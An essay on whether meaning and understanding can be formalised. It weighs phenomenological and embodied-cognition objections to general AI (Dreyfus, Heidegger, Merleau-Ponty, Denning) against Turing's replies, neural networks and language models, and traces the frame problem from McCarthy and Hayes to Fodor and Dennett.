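# Can Meaning and Understanding Be Formalised? Objections to General AI from Phenomenology and Embodied Cognition

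## The claim in dispute and the terms it uses

Since the 1960s, when the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus opened the debate, philosophers and computer scientists have argued over whether a computer could understand the world as people do. Critics of AI hold that human understanding depends on bodily skill, needs and shared practice, and that no formal system captures these. Their opponents reply that understanding is a matter of how a system is organised, and that a machine could be organised in the same way. Much of the argument concerns the prospects of general AI, a machine able to do the full range of intellectual work people do, including work nobody prepared it for.

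The critics draw mostly on phenomenology and embodied cognition. Phenomenology is the philosophical study of experience as people live it. The phenomenologists most relevant here, Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, wrote at length about skilled everyday activity. Embodied cognition is the family of views on which thinking depends on the body and its dealings with the world as well as on the brain's processing. It includes enactivism, the view that a living being brings forth a meaningful world through the activity by which it keeps itself alive. Many of those who reply to the critics are functionalists, who define a mental state by its causes, its effects and its relations to other states, whatever it is made of. For example, they define pain as the state that injury causes and that makes a creature wince and want relief, a definition that does not require nerve tissue.

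### What the host knows

Suppose a guest says "it's cold in here", and the host closes a window, although the guest didn't explicitly ask for that. Linguists call such a remark an indirect speech act, because the speaker uses a sentence of one form (here a statement) to do something else (here to make a request). The University of Edinburgh's *Pragmatics > Language as action* lists seven ways of getting a window closed, from "I'm cold" to "Did you forget the window?", and only four of them mention closing anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* distinguishes the content of an utterance from its force, which the content does not determine. If a passenger on a crowded train says "You're standing on my foot", the content is that the listener is standing on the passenger's foot, and the force is a request to move.

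To make a machine respond as the host does, somebody might start by writing down one rule: if a guest says that the room is cold and a window is open, close the window. The rule depends on facts, for instance that open windows let in outside air and that people dislike being cold. It also depends on social conventions, since guests tend to avoid giving orders and hosts want their guests to be comfortable. And it has exceptions. If the room smells of gas, the host should leave the window open. If the visitor is a surveyor checking the radiators, the remark is a finding rather than a request. If two other guests have just quarrelled, it may have nothing to do with temperature. Each exception has exceptions of its own, and the host copes with all of them without ever having listed them.

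Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Room, Read the Image*, built a test for AI systems out of such remarks and graded the remarks by how much the hearer must supply. Their scale runs from "Open the window", through "Can you open the window?" and "I wish we had some fresh air", to "The air feels stuffy", which mentions neither the window nor any wish. To understand remarks like the last one, the hearer must make two or more steps of inference and know who the speakers are to each other, which of them has authority, how close they are, where they are, and what action on what object is in question. This list of factors is useful, but it is far from a set of rules because it doesn't specify how the factors combine in a given situation.

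The philosopher John Searle thought the shortfall was one of principle. In a 1978 essay, which *A contextualist challenge* quotes, he argued that many sentences have a literal meaning only relative to background assumptions, and that nobody could build all of these into the meaning of the sentence. In this debate, "the background" means the unstated familiarity with things, people and practices against which any particular statement or act makes sense. According to *Towards a moderate contextualism about meaning*, Searle later came to describe the background as a set of capacities, including the ability to take part in social practices, rather than a stock of beliefs. This change matters for AI because an engineer can add a missing belief to a list of sentences, but it is much less obvious how to add a capacity.

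### Two senses of "formalise"

The computing pioneer Turing (1950) had already granted a good part of this. In his example, a driver can follow the rule of stopping at a red traffic light and going at a green one, but a fault may show both lights together. The driver may decide that stopping is safest, but that decision may cause further difficulty later. Turing agreed that rules of conduct for every eventuality appear to be impossible, but he denied that this shows people are not machines.

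His reason was that two sorts of rule were involved. He used "rules of conduct" to mean precepts that a person can act on and be conscious of, and "laws of behaviour" to mean laws of nature as they apply to a human body, such as that a man will squeak if you pinch him. People may lack a complete set of rules of conduct even if complete laws of behaviour govern everything they do.

"Formalise" is ambiguous in much the same way, and much of the later argument depends on which sense is meant. In the strong sense, formalising an ability means stating it in explicit rules over defined symbols that a person could write down. In the weak sense, it means having any computable process carry out the ability, including one that a machine has learned from data and that nobody can state as rules. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual definition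 of "computable", which covers every function (every pairing of inputs with outputs) that a Turing machine can solve. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that works through symbols one at a time under a fixed table of instructions. The definition does not specify which procedure must be used. For example, bubble sort and merge sort are different procedures that turn the same jumbled list into the same ordered one.

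The window example supports a conclusion about the strong sense, that nobody has written the host's rules and perhaps nobody could. A computable process might still close the window at the right moments. Turing gave a small demonstration that a program can follow exact rules its observers cannot find. He set up a program on the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage, that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds, and he defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the reply to an untried number.

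That demonstration makes failure to find laws of human behaviour weak evidence that there are none, but it gives no positive reason to think that such laws are computable. Turing accepted that the nervous system is not a "discrete-state machine" like a digital computer, since a small error in the size of a nerve impulse can make a large difference to what follows. He answered that a digital machine could imitate a continuous one closely enough to pass. Asked for the value of π, it could choose among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16 with suitable probabilities, and a questioner would find it very hard to tell its answers from those of a continuous calculating device. This is a good reply about outward performance, but it does not establish that an imitation of a process shares everything that matters about the process, and some critics rest their whole case on this point.

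### Symbolic AI, neural networks and language models

Symbolic AI, the dominant approach from the 1950s to the 1980s, was an attempt to formalise intelligence in the strong sense. Programmers chose symbols for things and relations, such as "window" and "open", and wrote rules for drawing conclusions from them. A symbolic host would contain a rule much like the one above, with its exceptions, and a programmer could identify the line that caused any mistake.

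A neural network, by contrast, is a large arrangement of simple arithmetic units in layers. The first layer takes in numbers, each layer multiplies and adds the numbers it receives and passes on the results, and the last layer produces the output. The multipliers (the network's parameters, or weights) start out more or less random. During training, a procedure compares the network's output with the wanted output and changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and it repeats this a great many times. Programmers write this procedure but do not set the weights by hand.

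Language models are neural networks of this kind that are first trained to predict text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers. Successive layers then adjust each token's vector based on the tokens around it, so "cold" gets different numbers in a sentence about soup than in one about a greeting. Finally, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If the tokens so far are x₁ to xₜ₋₁, training lowers the penalty −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where xₜ is the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.7 if the model gave the right token a probability of 0.5, and about 4.6 if it gave it 0.01. The formula has no term for guests or windows, so whatever the model acquires about them, it acquires because it helps with prediction.

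Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers and reward outputs that human raters or automatic checks approve. Many models also take in images, which another network turns into vectors, and many can issue commands to other software. For this reason, *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses "large language model" to include systems that process code, images and tool commands as well as prose. It calls the ordinary code around such a model a "harness". The harness calls tools for the model and feeds back the results, so that the model can act, observe and act again. An objection to a program that processes only text may therefore need restating before it applies to a current system, which may also process a picture of the room and operate the window.

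Every one of these networks is formal in the weak sense, because a person with the weights and enough time and paper could work out its output by hand. Hardly any is formal in the strong sense, because the individual weights do not stand for anything that a person has defined, and no one can read off from them a rule about hosts and guests. Turing anticipated this when he wrote that the teacher of a learning machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". An argument that nobody can write down the rules of common sense therefore counts heavily against symbolic AI but, taken alone, has little bearing on networks, which do not depend on anyone writing down such rules.

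### Three claims about general AI

People who deny that AI will ever understand as people do may be making any of three claims. The impossibility claim is that no computer could have general intelligence, whatever program it ran. The embodiment claim is that no computer could have it without a body and a social life. The methods claim is that scaling up present methods with more computation, data and parameters will not produce it. The impossibility claim implies the other two, but the embodiment claim is compatible with an intelligent robot, and the methods claim is compatible with a better design succeeding.

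Different evidence bears on each claim. To establish the impossibility claim, a critic needs an argument about computation in general, such as a proof that some human ability cannot be computed. No number of failed programs can establish it, because there are always programs nobody has tried. A single general AI running on an ordinary computer would refute it.

The relevant evidence for the embodiment claim comes from comparing people who lack a sense with people who have it, or models that learn from text alone with models that also have images or a robot's limbs. Turing wrote that a learning machine would have no legs and might have no eyes, but that the education of Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, showed that teaching can succeed as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions by some means. His example supports less than he suggested, because Keller had hands, hunger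 and a family. Her case is evidence against the need for sight and hearing, but not against the need for a body and a social life. Turing also suggested giving a machine the best sense organs that money could buy and teaching it English as one teaches a child, and he thought that people should try both approaches.

The methods claim is a forecast. The evidence for it consists of past predictions and their results, the trend in performance as models grow, and the mistakes that persist from one generation of models to the next, all of which go out of date. The claim also needs a date, because "present methods" meant only text prediction a few years ago and now includes images, tools and training by feedback.

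Campero and colleagues found the same kind of confusion in the neighbouring debate over machine consciousness, where they sorted fourteen prominent objections by their force. Some are objections only to the claim that computation explains consciousness, others concern practical obstacles, and others are claims of strict impossibility. Whether well-known criticisms of current algorithms, such as those of Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun, count as objections depends on what one infers from them. If they are grounds for expecting every digital approach to hit similar limits, they count against conscious machines. If they point towards another computational design that would work, they are not objections and may even be encouraging. Anyone who cites these criticisms against general AI must make the same choice between readings. The names of schools are not much help in making it, since Campero and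 colleagues note that "enactivism" covers a family of objections, from the claim that a mind's coupling with its environment is non-computable to the claim that only a living system can be conscious.

### Competence, grasp and experience

"Understanding" also needs dividing into competence, a grasp of what words are about, and conscious experience. In the first sense, the host understands the guest if the host does the right thing, tonight and whenever somebody says something similar. In the second, the host understands because "window" in the host's thinking is about windows and "cold" is about a temperature. Philosophers call whatever secures this connection grounding. The third involves experience, since the host has felt cold and there is something it is like to feel it. Campero and colleagues adopt this "something it is like" test for consciousness from the philosopher Thomas Nagel.

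Competence is the easiest of these to measure, though still not easy. Kim and colleagues gave eight models 102 items, each with a picture, an indirect request and four possible intentions to choose from. Google's Gemini 3 chose correctly on 93% of the English items and 88% of the Korean ones. Average accuracy across all eight models was only 45% on the most indirect English requests, though several of the models are small, and Gemini 3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 together averaged 70%. The researchers then shuffled the pictures so that each request came with the wrong scene. Gemini 3 still scored 80% in English, where guessing would give 25%. So the picture helped, as the researchers say, but the wording of the request and the four options must also have provided strong clues to the answer. A high score on this test is therefore some evidence of competence with indirect requests, but weaker evidence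 of the ability to interpret them from the surrounding situation.

None of those percentages could show that a model's word "window" is about windows, or that the model feels anything. Conversely, proving that a model has no experience would not show that it will fail to close the window. The debate about consciousness also contains separate questions. Campero and colleagues point out that one can believe that computation determines consciousness and still deny that digital computers can be conscious, if the computation in question has to be analog.

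General AI, as defined above, is a matter of competence. Objections about grasp or experience therefore need a further premise to bear on whether it will arrive, namely that a machine without these would eventually fail at the work. Many critics hold something like that premise. They expect a system with no grasp of cold, and nothing to lose from it, to make a mistake on some evening that its training did not cover.

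## What descriptions of skilled activity are said to show

The expectation that such a machine must eventually make a mistake rests largely on a description of skilled human action. Phenomenologists describe what skilled people are aware of while they work, and find few rules or lists of facts. Anyone who has driven home while thinking about something else can check part of this against their own experience. The two sides mostly accept the descriptions but disagree about how much a description of experience can imply about machines.

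### The hammer and the city

A carpenter who is hammering well pays no attention to the hammer. Heidegger called the hammer's way of being in such use "readiness-to-hand" and contrasted it with "presence-at-hand", the way of being of an object that somebody stops to inspect. Hooke (2023), in *Martin Heidegger's Concept of Understanding (Verstehen)*, describes the shift from the first to the second. The carpenter first understands the hammer practically, as something for driving nails. If the work goes badly, the carpenter may remark that this is the wrong hammer for the job. The carpenter has to step back further to state that the hammer is heavy, which treats it as a thing with a property.

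Heidegger went further in lectures he gave in 1925, which Dreyfus (2007) quotes in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*. He claimed that in a room people first encounter a "for writing", a "for going in and out" and a "for illuminating", rather than a desk, a door and a lamp. Dreyfus takes this to mean that someone leaving the room experiences only the possibility of going out and no door at all, even though an observer can truthfully say that the person used the door as a door.

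Adding the missing information to a database, such as that an object has a steel head and a wooden handle and that its function is hammering, would not answer Heidegger's objection. He held that such labels are just more meaningless facts. Dreyfus explains that the label leaves out the hammer's relation to nails and other equipment, to the purpose of building things, and to the skill of using one. An entry for nails would refer to hammers, planks and carpenters, which need entries too, and somebody who had never built anything could memorise them all without knowing when to pick up the hammer. Brey (2001), in *Hubert Dreyfus*, gives the example of a carpenter facing an intruder, to whom the same hammer is a weapon. A programmer can easily add "can serve as a weapon", but the program still needs a way to determine when that fact matters, which is one form of the frame problem.

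This is a good argument against a system that stores separate facts with labels attached, but it has less force against one that doesn't. In a language model, "nail" and "intruder" change the numbers that represent "hammer" in different ways. The model therefore treats the word holistically in a modest sense, though it doesn't follow that the model knows how to hammer.

Merleau-Ponty added an account of how skill changes what people see. He used "intentional arc" for the feedback loop between an active body and the world it perceives. The streets of a city look much alike to a newcomer, but after a year one corner looks like the way to the station, because what the person has learned has changed how the place looks. When a situation prompts no clear response, or the response disappoints, the learner starts to distinguish situations that used to seem the same. He also thought that people constantly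 move towards a "maximal grip", the best hold they can get on whatever they are dealing with. Visitors to a gallery, for example, step back from a large painting until they can take it in. They don't need to have the correct distance in mind, because standing too close feels like a tension and stepping back relieves it.

Dreyfus applied this to a classroom, in an example similar to that of the host and the guest. A teacher ignores the chalk dust in the corners and attends to the marks on the board, and feels drawn to open a window if the room gets too warm. In his account, long experience of classrooms has made the windows stand out at such moments, and the teacher does not search a list of facts about the room.

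### Four assumptions about mind and world

Dreyfus first used these ideas to criticise AI in a report he wrote in 1964 for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. He held that AI researchers had adopted an old rationalist picture of the mind. Sharkey, in *Dreyfus on AI*, follows him in tracing this picture from Plato through Hobbes to Leibniz, who hoped for a notation that would end all controversies. Brey sets out four assumptions that Dreyfus thought AI had taken from it.

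The biological assumption is that the brain runs a symbol-processing program much as computer hardware does. Dreyfus objected that brain research had produced no good evidence for this, although he granted that nothing had conclusively refuted it. Language models do not depend on this assumption. The designers of neural networks borrowed the idea of many simple, connected units from nerve cells, but a model would predict text just as well if brains turned out to work differently.

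According to the psychological assumption, people think by manipulating symbols under formal rules, whether they notice it or not. Dreyfus thought the evidence from psychology for this assumption was equally weak, and that descriptions of skill counted against it. A chess grandmaster, for instance, sees a meaningful position without first listing the pieces. A developer of language models can agree with him, since whether the method works does not depend on how people think.

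Dreyfus mainly attacked the epistemological assumption, that people could in principle express everything they understand in rules or definitions that hold in any context. A programmer who believes this can admit that people do not think in rules and still expect rules to reproduce what they do. Dreyfus objected that rules need further rules for their application. Brey's example is the word "hot", which may mean "at a high temperature" or "peppery". A rule that chooses "peppery" whenever the text has mentioned a spicy dish will go wrong if the dish has just come out of the oven, so the rule needs an exception, and that exception will need exceptions of its own.

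Language model developers make this assumption only in the weak sense of "formalise", in that they assume some computable process can produce the right behaviour. The regress of rules doesn't show that this is a bad assumption, because a network multiplies and adds without needing a further rule about when its weights apply.

The ontological assumption is that reality, so far as people can know it, consists of determinate, independent elements. Dreyfus replied that people experience whole situations first and pick out elements afterwards. A depressed person, for example, finds the world grey before noticing any particular thing in it. Part of the ontological assumption applies to language models. They receive text as tokens from a list that developers fixed before training, and get no information beyond what their tokens, images or other inputs carry. But tokens are not facts about the world,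 and the network processes them in relation to one another. Developers have to assume that enough of what matters in human situations leaves a trace in recorded data, which is a much weaker assumption than the one Dreyfus attacked but could still be false.

### From novice to expert

Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart developed the description of skill into a theory of how people acquire it. Their book *Mind over Machine* (1986) describes five stages, which they illustrate with driving and other skills.

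In the Dreyfus brothers' account, a novice driver follows rules based on measurable features, such as changing gear at a certain speed. An advanced beginner has met enough cases to use cues that nobody has defined, such as the sound of a straining engine. A competent driver faces too many cues to attend to them all, and so must choose a goal and decide which cues matter. On a motorway exit, this driver weighs the speed, the road surface and the need to hurry, concludes that the car is going too fast, and then works out what to do. A proficient driver approaching a bend in the rain feels at once that the car is going too fast, but still has to decide whether to brake or ease off the accelerator. An expert eases off without deciding to. The brothers concluded that rule-based programs could reach competence but not expertise, because experts no longer use the rules they followed in the early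 stages.

Chess was their other main example, and it allows a better test because players' strength is easy to measure. The brothers had an international master, Julio Kaplan, play at five seconds a move while adding up numbers he heard at about one a second. He more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. This is evidence that a strong player can find good moves with little room for deliberation. But the test involved only one player, and it doesn't show that strong players gain nothing from deliberating when they can.

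Other evidence suggests that grandmasters gain a lot from extra time. Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst (2003) used a chess program to count the blunders of 23 grandmasters in slow and rapid games, and found that blunders were substantially more frequent and larger in the rapid games. The brothers accepted that experts deliberate, but as Hooke reports, they thought experts do this by considering whether their past experience applies or whether they have missed another way of seeing the situation. They did not expect experts to use detached problem solving even when there is time for it. But working through sequences of moves and replies looks very much like detached problem solving.

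The psychologists Fernand Gobet and Philippe Chassy took up this weakness in *Expertise and Intuition* (2009). They accept that experts have intuition, and that it is fast and takes in a whole situation. But they argue that the Dreyfus theory fits the evidence badly, especially on the role of search in expert thinking. In their own theory, a chess master's memory holds many familiar groups of pieces, along with larger patterns that have slots for details that vary. Recognising a pattern brings promising moves to mind, which the player can then check by search. Gobet had already helped to build much of this theory of memory into a computer program. If the theory is even roughly right, a grandmaster's sense of just seeing the move has a computational explanation.

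### Knowing more than one can tell

Experts often can't explain how they do what they do. The philosopher Michael Polanyi summed up this "tacit knowledge" by saying that "we can know more than we can tell". In *The Tyranny of Tacit Knowledge*, Fenstermacher (2005) objects that many researchers in knowledge management later used "tacit" to mean "impossible to represent formally". Fenstermacher points out that a person's inability to spell out some knowledge does not imply that it can't be represented formally.

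Some knowledge stays tacit for the more ordinary reason that people pass it on by talking. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) revisit a 2014 study in which gravitational-wave physicists explained why they had ignored a fringe paper in their field. The decision rested largely on tacit knowledge built up through conversation, mostly spoken, within closed groups of experts. A model that learns from published text would have little chance to pick this up. But this is a gap in the data, which recordings of the conversations might partly fill.

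The computer scientist Peter Denning treats the gap as permanent. Sandle (2026) reviewed his book, *Turing's Mistake* (copyright 2027), in *Has AI been chasing the wrong dream since Alan Turing?* in July 2026, and takes the book's central question to be which parts of human intelligence people should not mistake for computation. The publisher's announcement, *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, lists Denning's five domains of tacit knowledge: common sense, everyday dealings with other people and surroundings, feelings and perceptions, performance skills, and social and historical culture.

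Denning's argument rests on what he calls the representation problem. Before a machine can compute anything, someone or something must encode the data and instructions in a physical form it can process. He argues that tacit knowledge is hard to encode because nobody knows what to measure in the body to reveal it. A virtuoso violinist cannot tell a pupil how to produce beautiful music, so nobody can tell a machine how to do it either.

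The weak step in this argument is the inference that nothing can encode a skill if nobody can put it into words. Neural networks acquire skills that nobody has put into words, as Hooke's discussion of AlphaGo illustrates. AlphaGo, a program made by DeepMind, beat a world champion at the board game Go in 2016. Its engineers did not write down expert players' strategies for it to follow. It improved by playing against itself, using reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens whatever leads to reward, and some of its winning moves baffled human experts. The network's weights physically encode the skill it acquired. Denning comes close to conceding that a machine can have a skill nobody can articulate, since he expects neural networks to develop a "machine tacit knowledge" that people cannot understand.

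The remaining claim is that machines cannot acquire human tacit knowledge in particular. In support, Denning says that a robot violinist without a biological body could not grasp how the musician feels. That may well be true, but it concerns experience and gives no reason to expect the robot to play badly. Unclear feedback is a more worrying problem for competence. Every game of Go ends in a win or a loss, so AlphaGo always had a score to learn from. A machine gets a less clear signal when a guest says that the room is cold and then politely puts up with the wrong response.

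### What experience leaves out

The same weak inference threatens the phenomenological argument as a whole, since not experiencing any calculation is poor evidence that none is going on. People see depth at a glance without noticing that their brains compare slightly different images from the two eyes, and they speak grammatically without being able to state most of the grammar.

Hooke quotes Dreyfus's account of learning to drive, in which learners begin by following rules slowly and awkwardly and then reach a point where they can perform automatically. At that point, Dreyfus wrote, people do not "seem" to be dropping the same rigid rules into unconsciousness. How it seems to the driver is good evidence about the driver's experience but weak evidence about the mechanism. Dreyfus made a concession on this point in 2007. Responding to the objection that people mostly feel no pull towards an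 optimal grip, he said that an airport's radio beacon may be guiding a plane all the time, even though it gives no warning signal while the plane stays on course. But if people can be guided without feeling it, computation can also go on in them without their feeling it.

Dreyfus based his view of the mechanism on neuroscience as well as experience, drawing on the neuroscientist Walter Freeman's studies of the brains of alert, moving rabbits. In Freeman's model, when a hungry rabbit sniffs out a carrot, neurons that fire together in its olfactory bulb (the part of the brain that first handles smells) strengthen their connections. The next time the rabbit meets a similar smell, activity across the whole bulb settles into a characteristic pattern, as a ball rolls to the bottom of a bowl. Freeman reported that the pattern reflects what the smell has meant to the animal rather than the stimulus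 itself, and that learning a new smell shifts all the other patterns. Dreyfus saw this as a possible physical basis for the intentional arc, because each experience changes how everything else appears.

Freeman had also programmed his model on a digital computer. Dreyfus accepted that this was possible, and in a note he proposed adding a form of reinforcement learning to explain how the rabbit gets to the carrot. So by 2007 the best-known critic of AI objected to internal representations of the world, but did not claim that no computable process could produce skilled coping. He left open whether a program like Freeman's would behave intelligently.

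As with the rabbit, learning one thing can affect how a language model handles others, because each adjustment during training changes weights that the model also uses for many other purposes. But developers usually fix the weights before release, so a released model, unlike the rabbit, does not go on reshaping its perception with every encounter. Other software may keep notes for it.

### A body very much like ours

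Even a working version of Freeman's model would not have satisfied Dreyfus. People notice what is significant for them, and that depends on their needs, their size, their ways of moving, and how they and their culture understand themselves. A program would therefore have to model "a body very much like ours", with human needs, desires, pleasures, pains, ways of moving and culture. Without such a model, he concluded, things could not be significant for the program in the way it would need to learn to act intelligently in the human world. He thought there was no chance of building supercomputers that held such detailed models.

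Dreyfus claims that this is difficult but doesn't prove that it is impossible. He asks for a model of a body, so a sufficiently detailed simulation would do. He also leaves room for a machine that has different needs from ours and finds different things significant, although he would expect it to cope poorly with human affairs. He doesn't specify how closely a machine must resemble a human. It seems unlikely that every human pleasure and pain is necessary, but his argument doesn't show which ones a designer could omit.

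Brey had already found Dreyfus's earlier statements about the body unclear, and he separated two readings. The first is that a body is necessary for having intelligence, which is plausible for perception and movement but not for abstract thought, since people who lose limbs or become paralysed can still reason. The second, that a body is necessary for developing intelligence, is more plausible, because children first use words and numbers for things they can see and handle, and abstract thinking may grow out of this. But Brey is describing how human children learn, and a further argument is needed to show that every learner must learn the same way.

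Dreyfus's requirement makes a human-like AI look very hard to build. Whether it makes general AI equally hard depends on what intellectual work requires. A host closes the window partly because cold rooms matter to the host. A machine might only need to predict accurately what matters to the guest, which is less demanding, unless such predictions always fail somewhere because the machine lacks real concern. Dreyfus evidently expected that they would, but no description of hammering or driving could establish this.

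### Heidegger without Dreyfus

Some readers of Heidegger think Dreyfus took the wrong argument from him. Dreyfus holds that understanding is fundamentally know-how. Hooke objects that this makes practical success the test of understanding, so any machine that succeeds would count as understanding. Dreyfus required skilled coping to be a fluid response to the situation that tends towards an optimum, and Hooke thinks systems like AlphaGo meet this condition.

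AlphaGo is a weaker case than Hooke suggests. Go has 361 points, fixed rules and a clear winner, and Dreyfus expected computers to do well in closed formal worlds like this. AlphaGo never has to detect that something off the board has become relevant. Hooke also concedes that machines still struggle with dexterity and athletic skill. The general objection still holds, however, because an argument that judges machines by whether they succeed gets weaker each time they learn to do something new.

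Hooke instead reads "understanding" in Heidegger as referring, at the deepest level, to a being's understanding of its own existence. Heidegger does mention that people say they understand something when they can manage it, but Hooke takes this as a provisional starting point that Dreyfus mistook for the conclusion. Dreyfus was aware of the wider issue, since in a note he set aside the meaning peculiar to human beings, who take a stand on their own being, to concentrate on the significance that people share with animals. Hooke's reading keeps AlphaGo from being a counterexample to Heidegger. But if understanding no longer consists in successful performance, a machine's lack of it no longer predicts that the machine will fail at any task, and the argument loses most of its bearing on general AI.

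Others find the shared world in language itself. The essay *Being-in-the-World-Model*, from the Substack newsletter millermanschool, argues that language models come closer to what Heidegger meant by "world" than "world models" do. World models are systems that learn to predict how physical scenes develop, and many researchers expect them to supply the understanding that language models lack. On the essay's account, they deal with things inside a world, whereas Heidegger meant the horizon of meaning within which things can show up as what they are. The essay links language to this horizon through his description of language as "the house of Being", though it allows that most of what language models produce may be what he called idle talk.

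People write differently under stress, so a language model that has learned from their writing would reason differently when a prompt conveys stress, even if it had no moods. This makes it hard to credit the essay's suggestion that such shifts may show something like moods. The essay's point about the shared world is more substantial. *Speaking the language of the computer* recounts that AI researchers once wrote descriptions of stereotyped situations, such as a restaurant meal or a birthday party, and found that a computer would need a master description of all the contexts of everyday life to choose among them. Nobody managed to write this master description, which would have been a formal substitute for Heidegger's shared world. Language models learn from text that people wrote in those contexts, so they may have acquired much of the substitute without anyone writing it. A follower of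 Dreyfus can answer that people do not write down what every reader already knows. For example, a teacher who writes "open windows" on the board assumes that the words will not move the windows, and hardly anyone has had a reason to say so.

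## Whether relevance can be reduced to rules or learned

Even if a team wrote down everything that readers already know, including that words on a blackboard do not move windows, their program would still have to find the few facts, out of millions, that mattered at a given moment. Marvin Minsky, who ran MIT's AI laboratory, was convinced that a few million facts about objects and their functions would give a machine common sense. Dreyfus thought the real problem was knowing which facts were relevant in a given situation, and that no system of rules could solve it.

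### The regress of rules

His argument has four steps:

1. A program that acts by rules needs a rule for the situation it is in.
2. Any such rule suits some situations and not others, so something must determine whether it applies here.
3. If a second rule determines this, the second rule also suits some situations and not others, and it needs a third.
4. The program therefore needs endlessly many rules, or else at some point it applies a rule without a further rule to guide it.

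Ludwig Wittgenstein had already found the same regress in arithmetic. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) he imagined a pupil who has learned to write the series 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. After 1,000 the pupil writes 1,004, 1,008 and 1,012, and insists that this is going on in the same way. The teacher can explain what "add 2" means, but the pupil can misread that explanation and any further one. Wittgenstein still thought that people follow rules. He concluded that there must be a way of grasping a rule that isn't an interpretation of it, and that people show this grasp in what they do, after training and within a shared practice.

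Dreyfus aimed the argument at Minsky's "frames". A frame is a stored description of a typical situation, with slots to fill and default values for unstated details. Minsky's frame for a child's birthday party had slots for clothes, a present, games, decorations and a cake. In one story, Jane is going to Jack's party. She wonders whether he would like a kite, then shakes her piggy bank. A program with the party frame can work out that she needs money for a present. Roger Schank and Robert Abelson's "scripts" added an order of events. With a restaurant script, a program can infer that a customer who ordered lobster and left a tip also ate the lobster.

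But a system of frames, as Dreyfus put it, "isn't in a situation". The program needs a way to identify a birthday party, since balloons, a cake and a parcel could also mean a retirement party or a shop window. A further frame could list the features that identify birthday parties, but the program would then need another frame to select that list, and so on. Dreyfus took this regress as a sign that the whole approach was wrong.

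### The frame problem in logic

The frame problem began as something much narrower, and despite the name it has nothing to do with Minsky's frames. McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, wanted a program that would decide what to do by inferring, in a formal language, that a certain strategy would achieve its goal. Such a program must work out what the world will be like after each action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates the difficulty with two formulae, which amount to this:

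- After Paint(x, c), object x has colour c.
- After Move(x, p), object x is at position p.

Suppose somebody paints a red object blue and then moves it from the house to the garden. Anyone would conclude that it is now blue and in the garden. The formulae imply only that it is in the garden, because they don't rule out that moving an object changes its colour. The programmer can add a "frame axiom" stating that moving an object doesn't change its colour, and another stating that painting it doesn't change its position. But most actions leave most properties unchanged, so M actions and N properties require almost M × N of these axioms. With 100 actions and 1,000 properties, that is nearly 100,000.

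A single default would be far shorter: an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. Classical logic cannot express this because a default must give way to exceptions, and in classical logic adding a premise never removes a conclusion. Researchers therefore devised logics in which new information can cancel a conclusion, but these had problems too. In the "Yale shooting problem", somebody loads a gun, waits and then shoots a victim. A logic that only minimises unexplained changes does not determine whether the victim dies or the gun unloads itself during the wait, because each story contains one change.

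Later work dealt with such cases. Raymond Reiter, for instance, used one formula for each property. In the formula for colour, an object has colour c after an action if and only if the action was painting it c, or it already had colour c and the action was not painting it something else. The 1,000 properties then need about 1,000 formulae. The encyclopedia calls the technical problem "more-or-less solved". However, Reiter's method assumes that the programmer has listed every way in which an object's colour can change, and the formula above omits moving the object into a pot of paint.

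### The wide frame problem

Philosophers were more interested in how anyone could complete such a list. Jerry Fodor asked how a robot's program could determine which of its beliefs to reconsider after the robot acts. When a robot takes a cup from a cupboard, the teapot stays where it was, but a spoon in the cup moves with the cup. Many symbolic programs used what Drew McDermott called the "sleeping dog" strategy, updating only the facts that an action directly concerns. This is quick, but the program would still record the spoon as being in the cupboard.

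Telling the robot to check only what is relevant is not enough, because relevance changes with the task. If the robot is making tea, it matters that the cup is now within reach of the teapot, but if it is cleaning the cupboard, it matters that the shelf where the cup stood is now clear. Fodor argued that we cannot limit in advance what may be relevant to what, just as evidence from one science can unexpectedly count against a theory in another. He called the question of when to stop checking "Hamlet's problem".

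Dreyfus gave the example of someone betting on a horse race. Bettors usually consider a horse's age, past wins and jockey, but if the horse is allergic to goldenrod and goldenrod is in flower beside the track, the allergy may decide the race. A programmer can easily add allergies to the list of factors. Crease (2019) recounts Dreyfus's reply in *Why artificial intelligence has brought scientists and philosophers together*: the program would then need another frame to recognise when to apply the addition. Nobody would have much reason to list goldenrod before a race in which it mattered.

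Daniel Dennett illustrated the problem in *Cognitive Wheels* (1984) with a story about three robots. A robot's spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb, which is also on the wagon. The first robot pulls the wagon out and brings the bomb with it. It knew the bomb was on the wagon but had not inferred that moving the wagon would move the bomb. The second robot is designed to work out the side effects of its actions. It has just proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls, and is still working when the bomb explodes. The third robot is designed to sort relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, and the bomb explodes while it is still identifying consequences to ignore. Dennett thought AI had discovered a deep problem about knowledge that generations of philosophers had missed, but he did not think the problem showed that machines cannot think.

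Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, calls the philosophers' objections "merely superficially related" to the original frame problem. This seems right historically, and solving the original logical problem does little to solve Fodor's. But anyone designing a machine for unfamiliar work still has to face Fodor's problem, whatever its origin.

### What a mechanism can do that a rule cannot

Turing's 1950 distinction between rules of conduct and laws of behaviour predates frames but applies here. The argument he was answering is roughly that people would be machines if they had a complete set of rules of conduct, but they have no such rules, so they are not machines. Turing called the fallacy "glaring". The same reasoning would show that Rex is not a dog because all poodles are dogs and Rex is not a poodle. The argument becomes valid if "laws of behaviour" replaces "rules of conduct", because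 Turing accepted that something is a machine of some sort if and only if such laws regulate it. But its premise is then that no such laws exist, and he knew of no circumstances in which people could say they had searched enough to be sure.

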